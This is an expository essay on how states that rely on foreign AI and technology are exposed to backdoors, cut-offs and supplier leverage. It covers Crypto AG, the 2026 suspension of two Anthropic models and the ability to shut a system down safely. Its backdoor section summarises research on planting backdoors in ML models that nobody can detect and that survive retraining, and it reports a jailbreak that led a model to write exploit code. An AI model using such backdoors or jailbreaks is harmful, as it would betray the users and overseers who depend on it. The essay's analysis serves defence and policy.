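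The case is weaker when it rests on the host's power to stop misuse. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, argues that technology companies are an important outside check because courts tend to defer to governments on national security and Israel's security agencies cannot be relied on to restrain themselves. People under surveillance may have no other check. But Microsoft acted only after journalists had published the story, about three years after the unit reportedly began storing the calls. A host looking for breaches of its own rules would be even less likely to notice a welfare ministry whose summaries leave out evidence that claimants need.

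Berger also doubts that companies are well placed to make these judgements, and warns that frequent cut-offs would drive security agencies away from foreign hosts. He suggests that American lawmakers consider giving their government a say. That might restrain an erratic company, but a foreign ministry using the service would then also have to worry about the American government ordering cut-offs for its own reasons.

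The welfare ministry gives up some control even if nobody ever cuts off its access. Microsoft decides when to retire the model that summarises disability claims and what will replace it. If the replacement does worse on claims written in the country's second language, parliament can question the minister about it, but the minister cannot postpone the retirement date.

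## Can hidden access or hidden behaviour be built in, and could the recipient find it?

Microsoft publishes its models' retirement dates and the conditions under which its staff may read a customer's prompts. A ministry can plan around those terms even if it dislikes them, but it cannot plan around powers that a supplier keeps secret. Customers, journalists and governments have accused foreign suppliers of hiding such powers in cipher machines, an office building, fighter jets and chips. They usually call such a power a "backdoor", but people use that word for at least four different things, and evidence of one is often not evidence of another.

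### Four meanings of "backdoor"

Suppose one of the supplier's engineers logs in from abroad to the hypothetical police force's face-recognition system. If the contract allows remote maintenance and the log records the login, the access is not hidden. The force may still have been careless to allow it, because an engineer who can repair the software can probably also copy the watchlist. If the contract does not mention such logins, the supplier has undeclared access. The supplier might also have concealed a command that shuts the system down. Whoever trained the model might have taught it to ignore anyone wearing a particular badge while recognising everyone else as usual.

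| What it is | Who could put it there | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared remote maintenance | Supplier, with the recipient's agreement | The contract and the log of each session |
| Undeclared access to data or equipment | Supplier, a subcontractor that installs or services the equipment, or an intelligence agency working through either | Unexplained network traffic, unknown accounts or hidden hardware; sometimes only a leaked document |
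| Concealed means of disabling the product | Supplier, or the maker of a component such as a chip | Study of the code or circuits; otherwise, the day someone uses it |
| Model trained to behave differently on a chosen input | Whoever trains or retrains the model, or provides its training data | The triggering input, traces in the weights, or records of the training |

Declared maintenance is not really a backdoor, but it can be used to install one, because an update can add any of the other three. An ordinary programming mistake can let an intruder in just as well as a deliberate opening can, and a recipient that finds an opening can rarely tell whether someone left it on purpose.

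### Crypto AG

The best-documented case is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments. Boris Hagelin, a Swede, founded it in Zug in May 1952. Its first Swiss-made machine was itself sound. According to Swissinfo, it was so good that American intelligence had a special manual produced, which gave certain customers settings that were easy to crack.

In 1970 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the Swiss encryption company Crypto AG. They rigged its devices so that they could read what customers encrypted. More than 100 countries bought the devices, and DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm* lists Iran, India, Pakistan, Latin American military juntas and the Vatican among the clients. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s. The CIA remained an owner until 2018, when the company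 was split up and sold. The *Washington Post*, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF revealed the agencies' ownership in February 2020, using the agencies' classified histories.

Customers had the machines on their own premises and could open them, but this did not protect them because the weakness was in the cipher. The machines sent nothing to Washington, so a customer watching for suspicious signals would have seen none. American and German agencies intercepted the encrypted messages, as any country might, and could decipher them because they knew the flaw. To find it, a customer needed cryptographers about as good as the ones who had designed it, and a government with such cryptographers was less likely to buy its ciphers from a company in Zug.

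Some customers became suspicious, but without proof most did not leave. According to the *Washington Post*, Argentina challenged the company after the Falklands War of 1982. A company representative blamed an older device and assured the Argentines that their main machines were unbreakable, and they kept buying. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months. Nobody had told him about the arrangement, so he could not have confessed to it. After his release he voiced his own suspicions publicly and several countries suspended their contracts, but Iran soon resumed its purchases. Schneier on Security's *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020) notes that specialists had long known about the rigging and that the documents were new.

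Crypto used Switzerland's reputation for neutrality to attract customers, so a buyer that checked only the supplier's nationality would have been reassured. Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign intelligence services were behind the company, according to a parliamentary inquiry reported by SecurityWeek. Swissinfo reports that Switzerland also benefited from the intercepted messages, notably during a hostage crisis in Libya. Switzerland could therefore have warned Crypto's customers but had a reason not to.

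### Three accusations without proof

China built and paid for the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which opened in 2012. In January 2018 the French newspaper *Le Monde* reported, citing unnamed African Union sources, that technicians had noticed the network was busiest between midnight and two in the morning, when the offices were almost empty. They reportedly discovered that the building's computers were copying their contents to servers in Shanghai every night. A later search reportedly found microphones in desks and walls.

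China's ambassador to the African Union called the report absurd. The head of the union's Commission, Moussa Faki Mahamat, also denied it, though the Commission had a diplomatic reason to avoid accusing a major donor. Neither side published a forensic report. The Chinese construction and funding are established, but the claim of nightly transfers relies on the newspaper's sources. An engineer could have checked their account, because copying data in bulk leaves traces on the network.

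In 2020 Reuters reported, citing an internal African Union memo, that suspected Chinese hackers had taken footage from the compound's security cameras. Japanese cyber-security officials had tipped off the union. China denied that accusation too. Even if it is true, it does not confirm the earlier story, because hackers can break into a building's network whether or not the builder left them a way in.

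In March 2025, after President Trump paused military aid to Ukraine, European media asked whether the United States had a concealed means of disabling the F-35 fighters it had sold to allies. A spokesman for the German arms company Hensoldt suggested that this might be "more than just a rumor", according to The Defense Post. He did not elaborate, and the method he mentioned was withholding software updates. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme said there was no kill switch, according to Breaking Defense's *No, there’s no ‘kill switch’* (2025). Belgium's chief of defence said he had no indication that remote blocking was possible, and the Swiss defence ministry said that it was not.

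TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* found no evidence of a dedicated kill switch, but it found that almost all foreign operators openly depend on American support. The United States can withhold that support, so it has little need of a secret switch. American facilities prepare the aircraft's files of data on enemy air defences. The operators pay for this work, but American policy forbids them to run independent tests outside the continental United States. Many of the jet's electronic units are sealed, and only designated facilities may repair them. Israel alone has negotiated the right to install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, though it still needs spare parts from abroad. Stacie Pettyjohn, a defence analyst, told Breaking Defense that without updates the jets could still fly but enemies would be much more likely to shoot them down.

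On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American chip designer, to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, an AI chip sold in China, according to Fortune (2025). The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, it also said American AI experts had revealed that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. Both are reasons for suspicion, but neither shows that the H20 contained tracking or remote shutdown features.

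Nvidia denied outright that its chips contain backdoors or kill switches. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that hackers could exploit a built-in switch. It cites the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of 1993 with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. This is a good reason not to install a switch, but customers still have only Nvidia's word that it didn't. China also had political reasons to doubt that word. Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* reports that the American commerce secretary had explained the decision to allow H20 sales by saying that China should stay "addicted" to American technology.

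### Location checks on exported chips

American legislators now want to openly require one of the features that China suspected. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, aims to stop smugglers taking advanced AI chips to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad. The department could choose among several methods, including site inspections, statements by companies, and signals that reveal a chip's location.

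The bill had not become law by early December 2026. It was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding chip measures to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

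*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes the main technical option, in which a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 4 milliseconds is at most 400 kilometres away, allowing for the return trip. Several servers can narrow the area. The method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and it does not show who is using them or for what. Inspectors can learn more on site, but visits are expensive and the Commerce Department's enforcement bureau is short of money. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, adds that the bill provides only for "periodic" inspections, and that they should be unannounced.

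Because the law would be public, a location check would count as a declared function. It would not by itself let anyone read a recipient's data or switch off its chips. A recipient would still want independent testers to confirm that the part of the chip that answers a foreign server can do nothing else.

### The undetectability theorem

Engineers can at least study a chip's circuits, but a trained model is harder to examine because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that have no obvious meaning individually. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that searching for hidden behaviour is hopeless for some models.

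"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by altering the application very slightly. To everyone else, the model looks like one that an honest company trained.

A backdoor is undetectable, in the technical sense, if every efficient test flags the backdoored model and an honestly trained one as suspicious with probabilities that differ by only a negligible amount. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the key's length as the key gets longer. An efficient test can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing, though someone with unlimited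 computing time might still tell the models apart.

The theorem has two versions, which differ in what the tester can see. In the black-box version, the tester can only query the model. This version covers any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and assumes only that *one-way functions* exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on them. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the honest and backdoored models disagree, so ordinary acceptance tests don't help. Someone who reads the model's code might notice the mechanism, because the construction isn't designed to hide it there.

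In the white-box version, the tester has everything, including the weights and the training data. The proof covers only two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer built on random numbers. For one kind, it assumes that it is hard to find short vectors in high-dimensional grids, called lattices, and for the other, that it is hard to find a faint pattern in random data. In these cases, a customer could verify that the company used the right data and program and still receive a backdoored model, so the customer would also have to verify where the random numbers came from.

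The theorem does not show that any commercial system contains a backdoor, and the white-box proof does not cover the large models that governments now buy. Developers usually adjust those models' initial random values during training, and the 2022 paper leaves open whether its white-box backdoors would survive that. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also point out that in one of the two white-box designs, someone without the key can manipulate the model even more effectively than its creator can with it.

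Their own result covers deeper networks, and no amount of computing power would let a tester reliably tell the backdoored version from one without the backdoor. Whoever holds the key can find, for any input, a very different one that the model treats as almost the same. A face matcher could then be made to match pictures of two different people. The result holds only if the network's first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes, and the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. Most commercial face matchers probably do not meet those conditions.

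Other results favour the defender. Someone who can only contaminate a model's training data has less power than the company that trains it. Kaneko (*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, 2026) proved that if such an attacker alters only the labels, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule that triggers the behaviour. Those examples may be hard to get, since the defender must already have seen the trigger in use.

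Researchers can now find many of the hidden behaviours that other researchers plant in language models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the backdoor trigger from the weights of small models without running them. Neither method guarantees that a model it passes is clean.

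### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a user might get rid of a backdoor that nobody can detect, and compares this to washing your hands without first checking them for germs. The user avoids asking the model the question that matters, and works out the answer from its replies to other questions.

For example, suppose a program adds and subtracts two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of each result, and gets a random 15 per cent of sums wrong. A user who wants 20 + 30 picks a random number, say 64, and asks for 20 + 64, which gives 84, and 30 − 64, which gives 66 because results wrap round at 100. Adding 84 and 66 gives 150, or 50 after dropping the hundreds, the right answer. The user never gave the program the original sum, so a fault on that sum does no harm. All three steps are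 right at least 55 per cent of the time, so a user who repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common answer will very probably be right.

The trick works because addition follows a known rule that connects one sum to others. In a 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose true answers nearly follow certain mathematical patterns, such as a straight-line relationship or a short series of yes-or-no questions. It is far from clear that face recognition or assessing disability claims fits any of these patterns, and they call their results preliminary.

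A cruder remedy in the 2022 paper is to add random noise to several copies of each input and average the model's answers. This protects only against alterations to the input that are small compared with the noise, and too much noise makes the model useless. Retraining may also fail, because the paper proves that a supplier can build a network that the standard retraining method leaves unchanged.

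### Buying without proof

Inspection is still worthwhile because it can uncover honest mistakes, crude backdoors and computers that secretly send data abroad. But it cannot prove that a system has no hidden access or behaviour, so the recipient needs other grounds for deciding how much to trust it.

One is provenance, meaning where the system came from and who has been able to change it since. Crypto AG's customers would have needed to know who really owned the company, not just where it was registered. A buyer of AI should also ask who trained the model, on what data, and whether it is built on another company's model. A poor ministry may struggle to check the supplier's answers, but false answers at least give it grounds to end the contract. Training records and signed copies of each release would let investigators trace a fault later.

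Using several suppliers reduces the damage that any one of them can do. The police force could run two face matchers from unconnected companies. If officers act only when both report a match, neither company can cause a false arrest alone, but either can hide a wanted person. If officers act when either reports a match, neither company can hide a wanted person alone, but either can cause a false arrest, and there will be more false alerts. The force has to decide which danger is worse. It also pays for two products, and gains little if both use the same underlying model.

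Limiting what a system may do is often cheaper than searching it for hidden faults, and it works whether a fault is deliberate or accidental. A technician can block the system from contacting any address not on an approved list. A welfare ministry that lets a model approve claims can have staff check a random 2 per cent of the approvals, using evidence the model did not produce. If someone uses a hidden trigger to get 100 false claims approved, the sample has about an 87 per cent chance of including at least one of them, even if the staff do not know what the trigger is.

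Such limits are harder to impose on a weapon. An army can set a geographic boundary for its drones, but the drones' own software usually enforces it. If the supplier also wrote that software, the army is relying on the supplier to restrain its own product.

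## How much power does the ability to cut off supply give?

In June 2026 the United States withdrew two AI models from users worldwide by sending their developer a letter. It did not need a hidden switch, because American companies controlled the computers that ran the models, and the developer was subject to American law.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations that defend computer systems, and released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that block requests for help with hacking.

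Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

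At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required it to have a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply and that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models running.

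Lutnick did not explain the danger in the letter. Sacks said publicly that the Amazon technique allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws. It added that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases. It later reported that at least eight other models had reproduced the exploit, including a small, cheap one of its own. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but a *New York Times* report cited by Christakis in *The Anthropic episode* said that some of the officials involved also came to regard the document that prompted the alarm as misleading.

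Anthropic objected to the lack of a transparent process set out in law. It did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model.

### Is access to a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. The department regularly sends such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, which is an odd basis for a ban that also covered Canadians. He also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

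A more serious difficulty is that users of a hosted model receive its answers but not the model. American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, but the department has traditionally classed cloud computing as a service outside those rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's likely reply that a rival could ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. The essay points out that engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program with a lot of work, yet the rules exempt finished programs from this kind of control.

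Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible. He thinks it most clearly covers a model's weights, and arguably covers answers that would help someone build a controlled cyber-weapon. He is more doubtful about a ban on all foreign access. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that no other department had to review the letter beforehand, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", a reference to reports that Amazon's chief executive had alerted the White House. He added that AI companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

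The doubts about legality did not slow the cut-off. Anthropic obeyed within hours, and the first known lawsuit, filed by another company, came eleven days later. A lawyer's opinion that the supplier state lacks the authority to withdraw a hosted model therefore offers little protection to a foreign ministry that depends on it.

### What Anthropic conceded

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services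 the next day and to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds soon afterwards.

Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models, quickly report serious jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse, devote staff and computing power to joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard.

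*Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that the new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did, and that users complained within days. If a foreign ministry had acceptance-tested Fable 5 on 10 June, it would have had to repeat the test in July, because Anthropic and the American government had agreed to change the system, and neither had any duty to ask the ministry.

### How other governments reacted

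The European Union spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos, was offered it in early June and lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A European Commission spokesman said such export controls "should not be discriminatory against partners", as Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. Britain reportedly asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

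Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that it would be wrong not to learn from the episode. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he told reporters (Gillies and Ma 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). At the G7 summit that week, President Macron of France led talks on supplying the most advanced models to allies through "trusted partners".

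The French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced on 16 June that France would adopt a model based on technology from the French company Mistral. *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) reports that he also said the domestic intelligence agency had chosen the French firm ChapsVision to replace the American firm Palantir. Governments rarely prepare such decisions in four days, so the suspension probably helped Lecornu justify them more than it caused them.

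Many European politicians called the suspension a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues that Europe was not the target. American officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone, and they singled out foreigners only because export law, the quickest tool they had, applies to foreigners. He is probably right about the motive, but a government that is the target of a threat can at least negotiate. Britain could not, because Washington was not asking it for anything. Washington was putting pressure on Anthropic, which made the concessions.

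### Watching and denying

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how governments gain this kind of power. Networks for payments or data tend to grow around a few hubs, because a new user gains most by joining where the other users already are. A government with legal power over a hub can watch the traffic that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the *panopticon effect*, or deny others access to it, which they call the *chokepoint effect*.

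Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative in Belgium that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which made it very hard for Iran to receive payment for its oil.

Farrell and Newman argue that a government also needs laws and agencies suited to the task. They say the United States could monitor much internet traffic but had no comparable legal means of cutting others off. In June 2026, American officials stretched a law written mainly for goods and technical secrets to cut others off from AI.

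A hosted model lets the supplier state both monitor users and deny them access. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and American investigators with a valid legal order could demand what it holds. After the suspension, the company also promised to tell officials about significant patterns of misuse. That is far less than letting officials read a foreign ministry's prompts, but the government's use of its power to deny access still left it better able to monitor users. The government could neither monitor nor cut off a ministry that already had a model's weights and ran them on its own machines.

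The comparison with SWIFT has limits, because banks had no real alternative to SWIFT, whereas several companies sell capable AI models. Recipients have fewer supplier states to choose from, however. The United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in Nolan (2026), *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*.

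### A simple measure of leverage

*Supplier leverage* is the influence that a supplier or supplier state gains because it can withhold or degrade what a recipient depends on. Two quantities give a rough idea of its size:

recipient's loss = daily loss × days needed to find a replacement

leverage = recipient's loss − supplier's own loss

Suppose the hypothetical welfare ministry loses $100,000 for every day it cannot use its claims-summarising model, mostly in overtime and late payments. It would need 120 days to buy, test and connect a replacement. The supplier would lose $4 million in fees and reputation by cutting the ministry off.

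| Days to replace | Ministry's loss | Supplier's loss | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | $12 million | $4 million | $8 million |
| 60 | $6 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| 40 | $4 million | $4 million | none |

Halving the replacement time halves the ministry's loss, and here it cuts the supplier's leverage by three-quarters. If replacement took 40 days, cutting off supply would hurt the supplier as much as the ministry, so the threat would not be very convincing.

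The measure treats every day of a cut-off as equally harmful, which is seldom true. Claims pile up, so the hundredth day may be far worse than the first. If so, a quick replacement is worth even more. The measure also assumes that the cut-off lasts until the ministry has found a substitute. The American controls lasted 18 days, so a ministry that needed 120 days to find a substitute would have got its old model back long before then. But it could not have known that on 12 June, and the force of a threat depends on what the recipient fears will happen. Whether the recipient gives in also depends on the demand. The ministry might grant a concession worth $5 million to avoid losing $12 million, but not one worth $20 million.

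By this measure, most foreign users lost little in June. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and they could switch to Anthropic's older models or to a rival's. According to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), Europe was not significantly worse off in the short term, partly because its public services do not yet rely heavily on American models. But organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own defences had no equally good substitute.

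The Commerce Department made the decision, but Anthropic bore the loss of revenue. Anthropic's annual revenue is nearly $47 billion, according to an estimate reported by DW, or about $130 million a day, though only part of that came from the two suspended models. A supplier state can therefore make threats that its companies could not afford to make.

Recipients can also try to increase what the supplier would lose if supply ended. AI Frontiers suggests that Europe build data centres that American AI companies need, and that it work with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose factories belong to the same chip supply chain as the Netherlands'. The European Union might manage this. A small country with only one ministry's business to offer has almost no way to increase the supplier's loss, so it has to shorten the time it would need to replace the supplier.

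### Does supplying weapons buy obedience?

Governments have tried for decades to use arms supplies as leverage, with mediocre results. John Sislin's *Arms as Influence* (1994) covers 191 attempts by the United States between 1950 and 1992 to change a recipient's behaviour by offering or withholding weapons, fewer than half of which succeeded. Jennifer Spindel, in *Arms for Influence?* (2023), is also sceptical that great powers can turn arms sales into control over their clients.

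*US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation* (2011), by Patricia Sullivan, Brock Tessman and Xiaojun Li, found that between 1990 and 2004, with few exceptions, states that received more American military aid cooperated less with American foreign policy. This does not prove that aid makes recipients defiant, because Washington may spend most on governments that it needs and cannot easily control. But that would also count against the idea that a large supplier can give orders.

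These studies may understate leverage because they list only open attempts to use it. They leave out cases where a recipient expects a cutoff and quietly changes its plans before the supplier asks.

Turkey shows how an arms cut-off can fail. It invaded Cyprus in 1974 with American weapons, and Congress imposed an embargo the following February. Turkey kept its troops on the island and halted work at most American bases in Turkey, including posts that monitored the Soviet Union. The embargo was seriously harming American interests, and it ended in 1978 with the troops still there. Turkey had meanwhile founded Aselsan, a military electronics company, to depend less on foreign suppliers. The embargo was only one reason Turkey built an arms industry. According to Oyewole and colleagues, that industry now sells more drones with autonomous features to African states than any other country's does.

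### Ukraine, March 2025

The United States had more success with Ukraine, at least in the short run. On 3 March 2025, days after a public quarrel between Presidents Trump and Zelensky, it paused military aid. It then stopped sharing intelligence, which Ukraine used to find targets and detect missile attacks early. By 7 March, the American satellite company Maxar had blocked Ukrainian users from images it supplied through a US government programme. On 11 March, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States immediately lifted the pause.

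The measure helps explain why Ukraine agreed so quickly. Its daily loss included soldiers' lives, and no European country could replace American intelligence within weeks, although France said it was still sharing its own. Agreeing also committed Ukraine to fairly little, since the ceasefire would begin only if Russia accepted it too, and Russia did not accept it in full. Ukraine might well have endured a longer pause if the demand had been to give up territory.

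During the same days, Russian forces recaptured most of the land that Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region. The pause may have helped them, but Ukraine's supply lines there were already failing, so nobody can say how much the pause contributed to the defeat.

The United States withheld the satellite pictures to change Ukraine's position in negotiations, though nobody had accused Ukraine of misusing them. An army that uses foreign AI to pick out targets would be exposed to the same pressure, even if it obeyed every condition in its contract.

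### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions against the International Criminal Court and its prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May Molly Quell of the Associated Press reported in *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider.

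Microsoft has disputed the widely reported version, saying it never ceased or suspended its services to the court. But it also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of Khan, the sanctioned official. Both statements could be true if the court disconnected him itself to protect everyone else's service. In that case, the risk of a wider cut-off would have been enough to make the court cut off one of its own officials.

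The warrant stayed in force, so the sanctions did not achieve their main aim. By late 2025 the court was preparing to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package developed in Germany.

### Restraint, and the search for another supplier

A supplier's power to cut off a customer can protect people whom nobody else will protect. In September 1999, after East Timor voted for independence from Indonesia, militias backed by the Indonesian army killed more than a thousand people there. The United States suspended military ties and then arms sales, and international lenders threatened to withhold money. Within days, Indonesia's president agreed to let in foreign peacekeepers. The lenders' threat may have mattered more than the loss of weapons, but a government that keeps selling arms during a massacre can't credibly demand an end to the killing. Evidence of abuse also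 led Cellebrite to withdraw service from Serbian customers and Microsoft to withdraw service from an Israeli intelligence unit.

The June suspension may also have been meant to protect people, if officials sincerely believed that hackers could misuse Fable 5. But it was a poor way to restrain governments from misusing AI, because it applied regardless of how any recipient had behaved. Christakis notes that the order covered a French engineer protecting a hospital but not an American criminal. The American government's aims in the Ukrainian case and that of the court's prosecutor also had nothing to do with how the recipient used the technology.

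A recipient that fears a cut-off will behave more carefully only if it knows what behaviour will prevent one. This weakens a possible defence of supplier leverage, that fear of a cut-off for any reason makes recipients more careful in general. If a police force corrects its biased face-recognition system and then loses it in a trade dispute, it learns to keep a spare system but may learn nothing about bias.

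Recipients who can switch suppliers tend to do so. Indonesia, short of spare parts for its American jets, bought Russian fighters in 2003. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage for a while but encourage allies to depend less on American AI in the long run. When a recipient switches, the United States loses leverage over it, including over any abuses it later commits with another supplier's product.

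The most obvious alternative for many governments is Chinese AI, but China is preparing its own export controls. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies whose export would need permission, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The list includes technologies for models, agents and computing clusters. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the list is final, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

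The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Lutnick's order was aimed at access. The Chinese approach would be less restrictive for a foreign ministry that only wants answers from a model on a server in China, but the ministry would depend on its host as much as Anthropic's customers did in June. If it asked to run a restricted model in its own data centre, where nobody could switch it off remotely, the supplier would need Beijing's permission.

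Technology already public is exempt, so the ministry could still download an open-weight Chinese model, and neither government could then take that copy away. But many of the recipients most exposed to a cut-off lack the computers and staff to run such a model.

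## Can the recipient stop using the system without causing harm?

A recipient may also need to stop a system of its own accord, because a test has revealed a fault or because it no longer trusts the supplier. Switching the system off is usually easy. The hypothetical welfare ministry could shut down its claims-summarising model in a minute by cancelling its staff's accounts. But 10,000 new disability claims would arrive the next morning, and the ministry has reorganised its offices around the model. If it can't process the claims without the model, the minister may reasonably leave a faulty one running, because stopping it would hurt more people than the fault does.

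### What a safe stop needs

To stop the system safely, the recipient needs someone with the authority to order it, conditions set in advance for when to stop, a technical way to shut the system down without the supplier, another way to do the work, a plan for the data and a way to restart. The ministry may have all of these when it installs the model and lose most of them within a few years.

A named official should have the authority to stop the system without waiting for the minister, and a deputy should have it on nights and holidays. The official should not be the manager responsible for processing claims quickly, who has a reason to keep the model on. This authority becomes harder to use as the system grows. A middle manager can stop a pilot that handles 50 claims a day, but few would dare to stop a model that handles every claim in the country, even if the written plan allows it.

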